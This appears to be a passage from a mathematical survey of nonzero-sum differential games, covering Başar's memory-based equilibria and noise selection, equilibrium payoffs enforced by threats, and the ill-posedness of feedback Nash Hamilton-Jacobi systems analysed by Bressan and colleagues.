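Both players do worse than with open-loop plans, where each had a loss of 1/9 and the state ended at 1/3, because each expects the other to make up for slack. Suppose player 1 pushes a little less at the start and leaves the state slightly too high. Player 2, following the feedback rule, responds by pushing harder, so only about 63% of the extra distance remains at the end, whereas all of it would remain against a fixed plan. Pushing less therefore hurts player 1 less than in the open-loop game, and the same is true for player 2. Each starts by pushing at a rate of 1/4, compared with 1/3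 in the open-loop equilibrium, and has to push harder later.

Bressan also derives the system by dividing the game into N equal steps, as for the feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, except that the players choose simultaneously in each step. Letting N grow leads formally to the Hamilton-Jacobi system, but Bressan does not prove convergence. In the steering game, one step gives the open-loop cost of 0.111 for each player. The cost rises to 0.118 with two steps and 0.124 with ten, and its limit is 0.125, so both players do worse in this game when they can react to each other more often.

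In the tug-of-war game, the terminal rewards x and −x have constant slopes, and the solution is

V1 = x − (1 − t)/2, V2 = −x − (1 − t)/2.

The players use the controls 1 and −1 in every state, as in the open-loop equilibrium. Since neither strategy depends on the state, neither player can influence the other's control by changing the state.

### Remembering the past creates more equilibria

Letting feedback players remember earlier states can change the set of equilibria, even though the state equation is deterministic and earlier states don't improve a forecast made from the current one. In 1971, Avner Friedman's book on differential games and two papers, one by Foley and Schmitendorf and one by Lukes, concluded that linear-quadratic games have only equilibria that are linear in the state. Başar disproved this in 1974 with a two-stage game.

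In Başar's example, player 1 moves twice and player 2 once. Starting from x0 = 1, player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b at the same time, which moves the state to y = 1 + a + b. Player 1 observes y and chooses c, and the final state is z = y + c. Player 1 pays z² + a² + c² and player 2 pays z² + b². (Başar's version can also charge player 2 for the last move.)

Once player 1 observes y, its best choice is c = −y/2. If player 2 expects this, the equilibrium is a = −2/7, b = −1/7 and c = −2/7. The costs are 12/49 (about 0.245) for player 1 and 5/49 (about 0.102) for player 2.

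Now suppose that player 1 uses the rule

c = −y/2 + (y² − 1/4)/2.

The equilibrium is then a = b = c = −1/4, with y = 1/2. Player 1's cost is only 3/16, and player 2's is 1/8. At y = 1/2 the extra term is zero, so player 1 makes the best final move. If player 2 moves less, y is larger and the rule makes player 1 move less too, so player 2 has a reason to use −1/4 instead of −1/7. The threat is empty, because at any larger y player 1 would rather choose −y/2.

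Other multiples of a similar extra term give other equilibria, so there are uncountably many. As the multiple grows, player 1's cost approaches zero, which leaves player 2 worse off. Başar wrote in 1974 that such non-uniqueness was "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results" in game theory. The non-uniqueness arises because player 1 can predict y from the starting state x0 and the equilibrium moves, so many functions of x0 and y give the same final move as long as nobody deviates.

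Başar's continuous-time example, from 1977, contains a variant of the steering game. Player 2 fixes a plan at the start, while player 1 sees the state and remembers where it began. For any number m, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 uses

u1 = −z + m(x − x*(t)),

where x*(t) is the path that both players expect and z is its final state. If the state stays on this path, player 1 uses the constant control −z, which is the best reply to player 2's plan. If player 2 leaves the state a little above the path at time t, player 1's reaction multiplies the difference by e^(m(1−t)) by the end. Player 2's best plan is therefore u2(t) = −z e^(m(1−t)), and the final state is z = 1/(2 + (e^m − 1)/m).

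| m | Final state | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.380 | 0.144 | 0.103 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.072 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.037 | 0.267 |

With m = 0, player 1 does not react, and the result is the open-loop equilibrium. With a positive m, player 1 threatens to push the state further from zero if player 2 does too little. Since the starting state is fixed at 1, player 1's rule depends only on the time and the current state, so it has the form of a feedback rule. But it is a best reply only along one path, and a feedback Nash equilibrium requires a best reply from every state.

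### How a little noise selects one equilibrium

Suppose a small random shock changes the state y in the two-stage game before player 1 observes it. Then y can take any value even if player 2 does exactly what player 1 expects. Player 1 must therefore choose the best final move for every y, which is c = −y/2, so only the first equilibrium remains, however small the shock.

Başar proved a general version for discrete-time games in which the shocks are independent over time and can move the state to any part of the state space. Players then use only the current state in equilibrium, and letting the shocks shrink to zero selects a single equilibrium of the original game. In linear-quadratic games with normally distributed shocks, the equilibrium rules do not depend on the size of the shocks. Selten's idea of testing an equilibrium against small mistakes by the players is closely related. Başar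 notes that he and Selten submitted their papers to the same journal within a month of each other, in August and September 1974.

In the steering game where player 2 follows a plan, noise selects the equilibrium in which player 1 always replies optimally to the current state. The cost is then about 0.138 for player 1 and 0.103 for player 2. Player 1 does worse than in the open-loop equilibrium because player 2 does less work, knowing that player 1 will correct for it.

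Noise does not always make memory unnecessary. Başar found that if the next state depends on the last two states, the equilibrium rules under noise use the whole history. Memory also matters under noise if a player can see the other's actions directly. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) gives a game with noise in which the second controller knows what the first did one step earlier. The game has a continuum of Nash equilibria because the second controller can make its response depend on that action.

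### Which outcomes threats can enforce

For players with memory, Kononenko and Kleimenov characterized the set of all equilibrium payoffs in the Soviet tradition of positional strategies, and Tołwiński, Haurie and Leitmann did so using a different definition of strategy. In *Existence and uniqueness of a Nash equilibrium feedback*, Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz (2003) describe the result as the counterpart of the "Folk Theorem" for repeated games, in which threats can sustain many different outcomes.

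The result uses the zero-sum theory to measure the harshest possible punishment. Let w_i(t, x) be the payoff player i can secure from time t and state x if the other player abandons their own aims and tries only to make player i's payoff small. This is the value of a zero-sum game, which exists under the Isaacs condition. Starr had included the corresponding minimax strategies among the solution concepts for nonzero-sum games. Now take a path x(t) that the players can follow together, and let J_i(t) be what player i still receives from time t onwards if both stay on it. Threats can enforce the path if and only if

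J_i(t) ≥ w_i(t, x(t)) for both players and at every time t.

The condition means that, at every time, each player does at least as well by staying on the path as by leaving it and facing the harshest punishment. If it holds, each player follows the path and punishes the other as soon as the state leaves it. A deviator then gets at most w_i, plus an amount that goes to zero as the delay before punishment does. If the condition fails for a player at some time, that player can leave the path then and secure more, whatever the other does.

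At least one path meets the condition whenever the Isaacs condition holds. If each player uses the strategy that would secure w_i against a hostile opponent, w_i never falls along the resulting path. At the final time w_i equals the player's terminal reward, so each player ends up with at least as much as w_i was at any earlier time. Running costs do not change the argument, because one can treat the accumulated cost as an extra state variable.

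For an example, we limit the controls in the steering game to values between −1 and 1. A player who wants to punish the other pushes the state away from zero at full speed. From a state x between 0 and 1 with time s left, the punished player's lowest cost is

(x + s)²/(2(1 + s)).

Suppose the players agree on constant controls −c1 and −c2, with c = c1 + c2 at most 1. Comparing the remaining costs with this punishment shows that threats can enforce the agreement exactly when

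(1 − c)(1 + 3c) ≥ c_i² for both players.

The controls c1 = c2 = 2/5 satisfy this, and each player's cost is then 1/10, less than in the open-loop or the feedback equilibrium. But c1 = c2 = 0 satisfies it too. In that case neither player steers, each has a cost of 1/2, and each refrains from helping because the other threatens to push the state away. Player 2 can also do all the steering, at a rate of up to about 0.81. The Stackelberg leader in the previous section could impose a rate of 1, but that required threats that grew without limit as the end approached, so it is not possible here.

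*Characterization of Feedback Nash Equilibrium for Differential Games* (Averboukh, 2010) gives an example in which one player can punish the other only by harming themselves. Player 1 controls dx/dt = u and player 2 controls dy/dt = v, with both speeds between −1 and 1. After one unit of time, player 1 receives −|x − y| and player 2 receives y. Player 2 therefore wants to move up, and player 1 cannot affect player 2's payoff. If the game starts with x = 1 and y = 0, player 1 can wait for player 2 to approach, then stay beside them and get a payoff of 0.

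If strategies can have memory, player 1's equilibrium payoff can be anything from −1 to 0. In the equilibrium that is worst for player 1, both players move up at full speed and stay one unit apart. If player 1 turns back, player 2 moves down to keep the distance at one, even though this lowers player 2's own payoff. The Hamilton-Jacobi system has no smooth solution here. However, player 2's value function is y + (1 − t), which leaves a single equation for player 1, and the generalised solution of that equation gives player 1 a payoff of 0, the best in this range. Averboukh also proves that any smooth solution of the system gives payoffs that threats can enforce.

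### Credible threats and the choice among equilibria

One way to make threats more credible is to replace the harshest punishment by a return to the feedback equilibrium. If one player breaks the agreement, both then follow the feedback rules for the rest of the game, and neither wants to do anything else. In the steering game, this threat is enough to sustain c1 = c2 = 2/5. With time s left, staying on the agreed path costs each player 0.02 + 0.08s, while the feedback equilibrium from the same state costs

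(0.2 + 0.8s)²/(2(1 + 3s)),

which is never smaller. This threat cannot sustain the equilibrium in which neither player steers, because a player would welcome the punishment.

The agreement still depends on immediate reactions. Suppose the players move in N steps. At the last step no punishment can follow, so both play the only Nash equilibrium of that step. Their moves at the step before can then affect how they play at the last one only through the state, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The only equilibrium without empty threats is the feedback one, and its costs approach 1/8 as N grows. With a short reaction time, the agreement is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player can gain a little by breaking it near the end.

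Accepting approximate equilibria does not reduce the number of outcomes. *Notes on differential games* (Chistyakov, 2021) gives a two-player game with infinitely many outcomes that are limits of approximate equilibria. If the players use open-loop plans, two equilibria stand out because every other outcome is worse for both players than at least one of them. Neither of the two is better for both players, so they face the problem in the "Battle of the Sexes", where both want to coordinate but each prefers a different equilibrium. Chistyakov concludes that one cannot properly define a value function for nonzero-sum games in general. *Approximate public-signal correlated equilibria for nonzero-sum differential games* (2017) constructs approximate equilibria in which the players share a random signal, and proves that the limits of these equilibria give payoffs that threats can enforce.

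This multiplicity remains when the dynamics include random noise, if the players can observe each other's controls. Lin (2011), in *A BSDE approach to Nash equilibrium payoffs for stochastic differential games*, builds on work by Buckdahn, Cardaliaguet and Rainer to extend the existence result and the characterisation by threats to games with noise and more general costs. Players use strategies with delay that respond to the opponent's past controls, so they can detect a deviation however noisy the state is. Başar's selection works because players see only the state, and with noise they cannot tell a deviation from a shock.

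### Existence or a single prediction

Strategies with memory therefore guarantee that an equilibrium exists under the Isaacs condition, but there are usually infinitely many equilibrium payoffs, and some are very bad for every player. According to Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz, Kleimenov proposed several ways to choose among them, but none satisfies dynamic programming, so the payoff a method selects now may differ from the one it would select later in the game. Feedback equilibria satisfy dynamic programming by construction, but finding one requires solving the Hamilton-Jacobi system.

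Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz connect the two approaches in a simple game. The state follows dx/dt = u + v with both controls between −1 and 1, and each player has only a terminal reward. They look for pairs of feedback rules that give payoffs the players could also enforce with threats. Even simple examples have many such pairs, some of them uninteresting, so Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz add a requirement. If one reachable final state is best for both players, the rules must lead there. The same must hold if the game stops earlier, with the equilibrium payoffs at that time as its terminal rewards. They prove that such rules exist and all give the same payoffs for a large class of terminal rewards, including continuous ones with finitely many peaks and troughs.

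The proof constructs the rules explicitly over short time intervals and then joins the intervals. Joining them is difficult because the payoffs generally jump as the state crosses certain points and have no natural definition there. The paper leaves open how to extend the construction to more than one state variable. For games in general, *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* describes solving the coupled equations as rarely feasible beyond a few dimensions, because the computation grows so quickly with the number of state variables. That difficulty is separate from ill-posedness, which can make the solution unreliable even with unlimited computing power.

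## Ill-posedness with a single state variable

Ill-posedness can appear with only two players and one state variable. It depends mainly on whether the players want to move the state in the same direction or in opposite directions.

To see this, we keep the dynamics dx/dt = u1 + u2 and the effort costs u_i²/2 of the two small games, but let the terminal rewards ψ1 and ψ2 be any smooth functions of the final state. Each player's equilibrium control is still the slope of that player's value function, u_i = p_i, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equations are still

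∂V1/∂t + p1²/2 + p1 p2 = 0,

∂V2/∂t + p2²/2 + p1 p2 = 0.

Bressan and Shen (2004), in *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games*, use this game as their main one-dimensional example.

### Equations for the slopes

The value functions enter these equations only through their derivatives, so we can follow the slopes p1 and p2 instead. Let s = T − t be the time to go. Differentiating both equations with respect to x gives

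∂p1/∂s = (p1 + p2) ∂p1/∂x + p1 ∂p2/∂x,

∂p2/∂s = p2 ∂p1/∂x + (p1 + p2) ∂p2/∂x,

with p_i = ψ_i′(x) at s = 0. The coefficients on the right form a matrix with rows (p1 + p2, p1) and (p2, p1 + p2). Its eigenvalues are the numbers λ that satisfy (p1 + p2 − λ)² = p1 p2, so

λ = p1 + p2 ± √(p1 p2).

Suppose the slopes are constant apart from a small disturbance. If the eigenvalues are real and different, two weighted sums of the disturbances in p1 and p2 each satisfy an equation ∂w/∂s = λ ∂w/∂x, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Each solution depends only on x + λs, so it is a pattern that keeps its shape and moves at speed λ in ordinary time. The state moves at speed p1 + p2, so one pattern moves ahead of the state and the other falls behind it.

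The speeds are real if p1 and p2 have the same sign, which means that both players gain from moving the state in the same direction. If they gain from moving it in opposite directions, p1 p2 is negative and the speeds are complex. Disturbances then behave quite differently, because no pattern can move at a complex speed.

### Players who want the same direction

Suppose both players receive x(T). Then p1 = p2 = 1, both push upward with effort 1, and the state rises at speed 2. The sum and difference of the two disturbances travel as waves at speeds 3 and 1, respectively.

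Now change player 1's terminal reward slightly, so that its slope becomes 1 + w(x), and leave player 2's reward alone. To first order, the disturbances in p1 and p2 at time to go s are

[w(x + 3s) + w(x + s)]/2 and [w(x + 3s) − w(x + s)]/2.

Neither ever exceeds the largest value of |w|, however rapidly w oscillates. With other positive slopes a disturbance can grow, but at most by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of the larger slope to the smaller. With slopes 1 and 0.01, for example, the factor is at most 10.

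This bound disappears when one player becomes indifferent. If p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, both speeds equal 1, and only one weighted sum moves without changing shape. A disturbance w(x) in player 2's slope then produces a disturbance s w′(x + s) in player 1's. If w(x) = cos(kx), a ripple that repeats every 2π/k units of x, the disturbance in player 1's slope is ks times as large. The wavenumber k can be arbitrarily large, so real speeds are not enough for a well-posed problem. Bressan and Shen call a system weakly hyperbolic if all its speeds are real. With one state variable, it is hyperbolic only if the matrix also has a full set of real eigenvectors, which provide the weighted sums.

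The slopes can lose smoothness even when the speeds are real. If the two players have the same terminal reward ψ, their slopes are always equal, and the system reduces to ∂p/∂s = 3p ∂p/∂x for the common slope p. The solution satisfies p = ψ′(x + 3ps), so ∂p/∂x = ψ″/(1 − 3sψ″). Where ψ″ is positive, this derivative becomes infinite at s = 1/(3ψ″). The slope then develops a jump, and the value function develops a kink.

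Viscosity solutions deal with kinks only when there is a single equation. For the system, mathematicians turn to the theory of conservation laws, which also describes shock waves in gases. A weak solution must satisfy, for any two states a and b,

d/ds ∫ p1 dx = (p1²/2 + p1 p2 at b) − (p1²/2 + p1 p2 at a),

where the integral runs from a to b, and the corresponding condition for p2. This condition makes sense for slopes with jumps. Since the integral equals V1(b) − V1(a), it is also the difference between player 1's Hamilton-Jacobi equations at b and at a.

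In *Small BV solutions of hyperbolic noncooperative differential games*, Bressan and Shen (2004) use weak solutions to prove that equilibria exist. Their theorem allows any number of players but only one state variable, and it requires the system to be strictly hyperbolic, meaning that the wave speeds are real and all different. The slopes of the terminal rewards must also have small variation ("BV" stands for bounded variation), which is the total amount by which a function rises and falls, so the rewards must be close to linear. The weak solution determines a feedback rule for each player, and these rules form a Nash equilibrium.

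In the two-player game above, the speeds are real and different exactly when p1 p2 > 0. The theorem therefore applies when both rewards are nearly linear and either both increase or both decrease with the state. Buckdahn and colleagues call this a kind of cooperative case and report that the solution is unique.

The steering game, with rewards −x²/2, is not covered as a whole because the slopes vanish at x = 0. For x > 0, however, both slopes are negative and the speeds are −x/(4 − 3t) and −3x/(4 − 3t). Paths with these speeds that start from x = 1 at time 0 end at about 0.63 and 0.25. The equilibrium from x = 1 depends only on the terminal rewards between those two states, and the game's state also ends between them, at 0.397.

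Finite speeds can thus keep ill-posedness in one part of a game from affecting another. Suppose player 2's target moves from 0 to 0.1, so that player 2's reward becomes −(x − 0.1)²/2. At the end of the game, the players want to move the state in opposite directions when it is between 0 and 0.1, and the speeds there are complex. A small ripple in the rewards between the two targets would still not affect players who start at 1, because only the rewards at states well above 0.1 matter to them.

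### The tug-of-war game

In the tug-of-war game the rewards are x and −x, so p1 = 1 and p2 = −1. Each player pulls with effort 1, so the state does not move. The matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its eigenvalues are i and −i.

Now let the slopes be 1 + z1 and −1 + z2, where z1 and z2 are small disturbances. Keeping only first-order terms gives

∂z1/∂s = ∂z2/∂x, ∂z2/∂s = −∂z1/∂x.

These are the Cauchy-Riemann equations, which connect the real and imaginary parts of a differentiable function of a complex variable. Here z2 + i z1 is such a function of x + is. Differentiating the first equation with respect to s and the second with respect to x gives

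∂²z1/∂s² + ∂²z1/∂x² = 0,

which is Laplace's equation.

Laplace's equation also describes the steady temperature in a metal plate. If we know the temperature around the whole edge, the problem is well-posed, and a ripple of wavenumber k along one edge fades like e^(−ks) at distance s from it. In the game, s plays the role of distance from the edge, but all the data, z1 and its rate of change ∂z1/∂s = ∂z2/∂x, are given at s = 0. No condition at the far side rules out solutions that grow as s increases.

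Suppose that the terminal slopes have the disturbances z1 = ε cos(kx) and z2 = ε sin(kx). The solution is

z1 = ε e^(ks) cos(kx), z2 = ε e^(ks) sin(kx).

The table shows the growth of a ripple of size one millionth.

| Wavenumber k | Distance between peaks | Size after one unit of time to go | Time to go when the size reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.0011 | 1.97 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
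| 28 | 0.22 | 1.4 million | 0.49 |

These linearised figures are accurate only while the disturbances are small compared with the original slopes, 1 and −1, so 1.4 million is not a forecast of how hard anyone would pull. But with k = 28, the disturbance is as large as the original controls about half a unit of time before the end, and at earlier times "each pulls with effort 1" is no longer a guide to the solution. The rewards have changed by even less than one millionth, because a slope ripple of size ε corresponds to a reward ripple of size ε/k.

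Shortening the game does not prevent this growth, because the ripple reaches size 1 when the time to go is about 13.8/k, and k can be as large as we like. In a game that lasts a thousandth of a unit of time, a ripple with a wavenumber of about 14,000 still reaches size 1.

Jacques Hadamard, the French mathematician who introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in the early twentieth century, used Laplace's equation with data on one edge as the classic example of an ill-posed one. In Hadamard's example, z1 is zero at s = 0 and its rate of change there is sin(kx)/k. The solution is

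z1 = sinh(ks) sin(kx)/k².

As k grows, the data shrink to zero, but the solution at any fixed s > 0 grows without bound. In the tug-of-war game, these data arise if player 1's reward stays the same and player 2's reward changes by −sin(kx)/k³.

The linearised problem may even have no solution. Suppose again that only player 2's reward changes, this time by a smooth bump that is zero outside some interval. Then z1 = 0 along the whole line s = 0. By the reflection principle for complex functions, any solution extends across this line, so z2 must be analytic there, meaning that it equals its power series near each point. But these data make z2 zero on one stretch of the line and nonzero on the next, which is impossible for an analytic function. The linearised equations therefore have no solution with these data that is continuous up to the final time, even over an arbitrarily short period.

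Linear rewards are analytic, and for analytic data the Cauchy-Kovalevskaya theorem guarantees a solution close to the final time. If we replaced the bump with a sequence of analytic functions converging to it, each would have a solution for some time, but these solutions would not converge, because the problem with the bump has no solution.

### Why opposed players amplify a ripple

The growth comes from how the players react to each other's rules. At a state where player 2's downward pull weakens as the state rises (∂z2/∂x > 0), player 1, who wants a high state, has an extra reason to raise it, because the opponent will then be weaker. Player 1 therefore pulls up harder, and z1 increases as we work backward in time.

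Where player 1's upward pull weakens as the state rises, ∂z1/∂x is negative. Player 2 wants a low state, but a slightly higher one is now less harmful than before, so player 2 pulls down less hard and z2 increases. In the ripple above, player 1 pulls hardest exactly where player 2's pull weakens fastest as the state rises, and player 2 pulls least hard exactly where player 1's pull weakens fastest. Each player's reaction therefore enlarges the other's ripple. Steeper ripples cause stronger reactions, so short ripples grow fastest.

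If both players wanted a high state, player 2 would react in the opposite way. A state where player 1's pull weakens would be less attractive to player 2, and z2 would fall where it had been highest. One player's reaction would then amplify the ripple while the other's reduced it, and the disturbance would move along the line instead of growing.

The problem is ill-posed even when one player's interest is much weaker than the other's. If p1 = a and p2 = −b, with a and b positive, the eigenvalues are a − b ± i√(ab). A ripple moves with the state, at speed a − b, and its size can grow like e^(k√(ab)s). With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the growth rate is a tenth of that for a ripple of the same length in the tug-of-war game, but a ripple ten times shorter matches that game's rate.

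The advertising game has this conflict built in. Linearising its two Hamilton-Jacobi equations in the same way gives the eigenvalues

(speed of the market share) ± x(1 − x) √(p1 p2/(c1 c2)).

At the end of the game, p1 = S1 and p2 = −S2, since firm 1 values a larger x and firm 2 a smaller one. The eigenvalues are therefore complex whenever both firms have some customers. If all the constants equal 1 and the market is evenly split, a ripple grows at a rate of about k/4 near the end of the game. At that rate, a ripple of size one millionth with k = 55 would reach size 1 in one unit of time. Nobody knows the value firms place on their final market share to within one part in a million, so the feedback equilibrium of this game cannot be used for forecasting.

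Bressan and Shen conclude that, where the speeds are complex, a model based on feedback Nash equilibria "has no predictive power". The zero-sum versions of both games avoid this problem because one value function determines the other. Random noise in the dynamics also affects well-posedness, because it damps the shortest ripples.

### Games without a final time

The data that cause the trouble are the terminal rewards, so one might hope to avoid it in a game that never ends. Bressan and Priuli, in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, keep the dynamics dx/dt = u1 + u2 and let player i minimise

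∫ e^(−t) [h_i(x) + u_i²/2] dt

over all times from 0 onwards. Here h_i is a cost that depends on the state, and the factor e^(−t) discounts later costs. The cost W_i(x) that player i expects from state x no longer depends on time, and it satisfies

W_i = h_i − W1′W2′ − (W_i′)²/2, for i = 1, 2,

with u_i = −W_i′. These are ordinary differential equations in x. They usually have infinitely many solutions, and Bressan and Priuli accept only those that meet two conditions. W_i may grow at most linearly for large |x|, and wherever its slope jumps, the state must move away from the jump. They prove that the feedback rules from any such solution form a Nash equilibrium.

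If h1 and h2 both increase with x and their slopes lie between two positive bounds, an acceptable solution exists. It is unique if the slopes vary little enough. This matches the finite game, in which a shared direction also leads to a good result.

With opposed players, the finite and infinite games differ. For example, setting h1 = x and h2 = −x turns the tug-of-war into a game of running costs. In one equilibrium, player 1 pulls down and player 2 pulls up, each with effort 1, and the state stays put. Infinitely many other equilibria surround this one, and in those close to it, both efforts rise and fall slightly as x changes, repeating roughly every 2π units. Bressan and Priuli show that such multiplicity can occur when the slopes of h1 and h2 cancel exactly. Under further assumptions, they prove that there is exactly one acceptable solution if the sum of the slopes stays away from zero.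 They found it somewhat surprising that conflicting interests could lead to a unique equilibrium.

This does not make long finite games reliable. If we add a terminal reward to the discounted tug-of-war and solve backward, discounting reduces a ripple's growth rate only from k to k − 1. Ripples with k above 1 still grow, while those with k = 1 keep their size and correspond to the infinitely many equilibria with a period of about 2π. The infinite game avoids this source of instability because it has no terminal reward to perturb, but its equilibrium need not be close to those of long finite games.

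### Bounded controls

In the game that Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz studied in their 2003 article in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, effort is free, and only the limits of −1 and 1 on the controls hold the players back. Each player then moves at full speed in the preferred direction, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equations become

∂V1/∂t + |p1| + p1 sgn(p2) = 0,

∂V2/∂t + |p2| + p2 sgn(p1) = 0,

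where sgn(p) is 1 if p is positive and −1 if it is negative. If both slopes are positive, each equation reduces to ∂V_i/∂t + 2p_i = 0. The state rises at speed 2, and V_i(t, x) = ψ_i(x + 2(T − t)). If the slopes have opposite signs, the two terms in each equation cancel, V_i does not change with time, and the players hold the state where it is.

Without effort costs, the tug-of-war game is exactly zero-sum, and ripples have little effect on the outcome. Player 1 can always stop the state from falling by pulling up at full speed, and player 2 can always stop it from rising by pulling down at full speed. Suppose player 2's reward changes from −x by at most ε at every state. In any equilibrium, the final state must lie between the starting state x and x + 2ε, because otherwise one player would do better by holding the state.

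The difficulty arises where a region in which the players agree borders on one in which they disagree. Let player 1 receive x(T), and let player 2's reward fall to a trough and then rise to a peak:

ψ2 = −x for x below 0, x for x between 0 and 1, and 2 − x for x above 1.

Suppose there are two units of time left. Between 0 and 1 both players want to go up, and they stop at 1, where player 2's reward is highest in that region. Between −1 and 0, player 2 would get less than 1 by staying there, so player 2 also prefers to cross the trough and go to 1. Below −1, player 2 already has more than 1 and holds the state against player 1. Player 1's payoff is therefore 1 if the game starts just above −1, and about −1 if it starts just below. At exactly −1, player 2 is indifferent between staying and going to 1, so the game does not determine player 1's payoff.

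Both rewards are continuous in this example, yet player 1's equilibrium payoff has a jump of size 2. If the height of player 2's peak rises from 1 to 1.01, the position of the jump moves from −1 to −1.01. For a game that starts at −1.005, this small change in player 2's reward therefore raises player 1's payoff from −1.005 to 1.

Because feedback rules can jump in this way, Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz allow the state to move at any speed between the values on either side of a jump, so one pair of rules may produce several paths. The rules form an equilibrium if, for each player, the worst path they allow is at least as good as the best path after that player deviates. This must hold from almost every starting state, so it need not hold at exceptional points such as −1 in the example.

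With this definition, equilibria exist for the class of terminal rewards described earlier. The extra rule from the previous section, which favours a final state that is best for both players, selects a single pair of payoffs. Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz also prove that these payoffs are Pareto optimal among those the players could enforce with threats. The equations for the slopes would not have been enough to find these payoffs, because the usual method for solving such equations works only near final states where both rewards have nonzero slopes.

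The 2003 article left open whether the selected payoffs were stable. A year later, Bressan and Shen cited it as an example of games where one can construct an equilibrium by hand, from a few paths with constant controls, and where instabilities are hard to notice. Cardaliaguet took up the question of stability in a chapter of *Advances in Dynamic Game Theory* (2007). Buckdahn and colleagues, including Cardaliaguet, summarise the answer in a survey, where they report that the equilibrium payoff is highly unstable with respect to the terminal rewards, even though the extra rule makes it unique.

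## Ill-posedness with several state variables

With one state variable, the equations for feedback Nash equilibria are ill-posed where the two players want to move the state in opposite directions. With several state variables, disagreement along a single direction is enough to make the equations ill-posed, and players who agree about one direction usually disagree about another.

Let the state be a list of numbers, x = (x1, ..., xn), such as the two coordinates of a boat on a lake. The slope p_i is now a gradient, the list of derivatives of V_i with respect to each coordinate. For two lists p and ξ, the product p·ξ is the sum p1ξ1 + ... + pnξn. The Hamilton-Jacobi equations are

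∂V_i/∂t + H_i(t, x, p1, p2) = 0, for i = 1, 2,

where H_i is the value of p_i·f − L_i at the equilibrium controls.

### A test for every direction

We start from a smooth solution and add small disturbances Z1 and Z2 to the value functions. To first order, they satisfy

∂Z_i/∂t + ∂H_i/∂p1 · ∇Z1 + ∂H_i/∂p2 · ∇Z2 = 0.

The coefficients ∂H_i/∂p_j vary with time and state, but they hardly change over the length of a short ripple, so we freeze them at their values at one point. We then try a ripple with wavenumber k along a direction ξ, a list of length 1:

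Z_i = c_i(s) e^(ikξ·x),

where s is again the time to go and the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. Each derivative with respect to x multiplies the ripple by ikξ, so the pair c = (c1, c2) satisfies

dc/ds = ik A(ξ) c, and therefore c(s) = e^(iksA(ξ)) c(0).

Here A(ξ) is the matrix with entries ∂H_i/∂p_j · ξ. If it has an eigenvalue a + ib, the corresponding ripple changes by the factor e^(ikas) e^(−kbs), where the first factor only moves the ripple and the second changes its size. Because A(ξ) is real, its complex eigenvalues come in pairs a ± ib, so one ripple of each pair grows like e^(k|b|s). As with one state variable, k can be arbitrarily large, so no finite factor bounds the growth.

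The Fourier transform extends this argument from single ripples to general disturbances by expressing each disturbance as a sum of ripples. The integral of the disturbance's square is the same whether we compute it from the disturbance or from the ripples. A disturbance made only of ripples with directions near ξ and wavenumbers near k therefore grows about as fast as the single ripple. Bressan uses this argument to show that the frozen equations are well-posed exactly when one constant bounds the matrices e^(ikA(ξ)) for all k and ξ. This requires A(ξ) to have real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors for every direction ξ. Conversely, the equations are well-posed if we can choose real eigenvectors that vary continuously with ξ and remain independent.

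### Players whose controls do not interact

Suppose first that the dynamics and running costs separate, so that each player's control depends only on that player's own gradient. The matrix A(ξ) then has rows (f·ξ, v·ξ) and (w·ξ, f·ξ), for two vectors v and w. When each control is a single number,

v = (p1·∂f/∂u2 − ∂L1/∂u2) ∂û2/∂p2.

The bracket is player 1's marginal gain from an increase in player 2's control, and the last factor is how player 2's control responds to a change in player 2's gradient. So v·ξ measures how much player 1 gains or loses when player 2 reacts to a ripple along ξ. The vector w is defined the same way with the players' roles swapped. A player's own reaction does not appear because that player's control already maximises p_i·f − L_i, so a small change in it has no first-order effect.

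The eigenvalues of A(ξ) are

f·ξ ± √((v·ξ)(w·ξ)),

and they are real only if (v·ξ)(w·ξ) ≥ 0. This must hold for every ξ. If v and w are not zero and do not point the same way, it fails along

ξ = v/|v| − w/|w|,

because v·ξ is then positive and w·ξ is negative. After we rescale this ξ to length 1, it is the direction of fastest growth. If θ is the angle between v and w, ripples along it grow like e^(kγs), with

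γ = √(|v||w|) sin(θ/2).

The rate is zero only if θ = 0. With one state variable, v and w are numbers, so if both are nonzero, θ is either 0° (same sign) or 180° (opposite signs), and a small change in the game does not switch it from one to the other. With two or more state variables, v and w can form any angle, and if they are aligned, almost any small change in the game makes θ nonzero. Bressan concludes that the condition "generically fails" in two or more dimensions.

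Bressan and Shen give an example in which both players push the same object. For the boat, this means dx/dt = u1 + u2, where each player can push in any direction at a cost of |u_i|²/2. Then u_i = p_i, so each player pushes in the direction in which their own value function rises fastest, and v = p1 and w = p2. Even if the players want to land at only slightly different places, so that their gradients have length 1 and differ by 10°, γ is about 0.087, and a ripple of size one millionth with wavenumber 160 has grown to size 1 when one unit of time remains.

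The test holds if the two terminal rewards are identical, because the value functions then stay identical. Proportional rewards are not enough. Suppose player 1 receives ψ(x(T)) and player 2 receives 2ψ(x(T)), so that the gradients are parallel at the final time. Just before then, V1 rises by 2.5|∇ψ|² per unit of remaining time and V2 by 4|∇ψ|², but V2 would have to rise by 5|∇ψ|² to remain twice V1. The gradients therefore generally stop being parallel immediately before the final time, and the eigenvalues in some directions become complex.

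### Each player steers only their own coordinate

Now let each player control a separate part of the state:

dx1/dt = u1, dx2/dt = u2,

with effort costs u_i²/2. Write p_ij for the derivative of V_i with respect to x_j. Player 1 chooses u1 = p11 and player 2 chooses u2 = p22, so the equations are

∂V1/∂t + p11²/2 + p12 p22 = 0,

∂V2/∂t + p22²/2 + p21 p11 = 0.

Here v = (0, p12) and w = (p21, 0), which are perpendicular whatever the rewards. The eigenvalues are

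p11 ξ1 + p22 ξ2 ± √(p12 p21 ξ1 ξ2).

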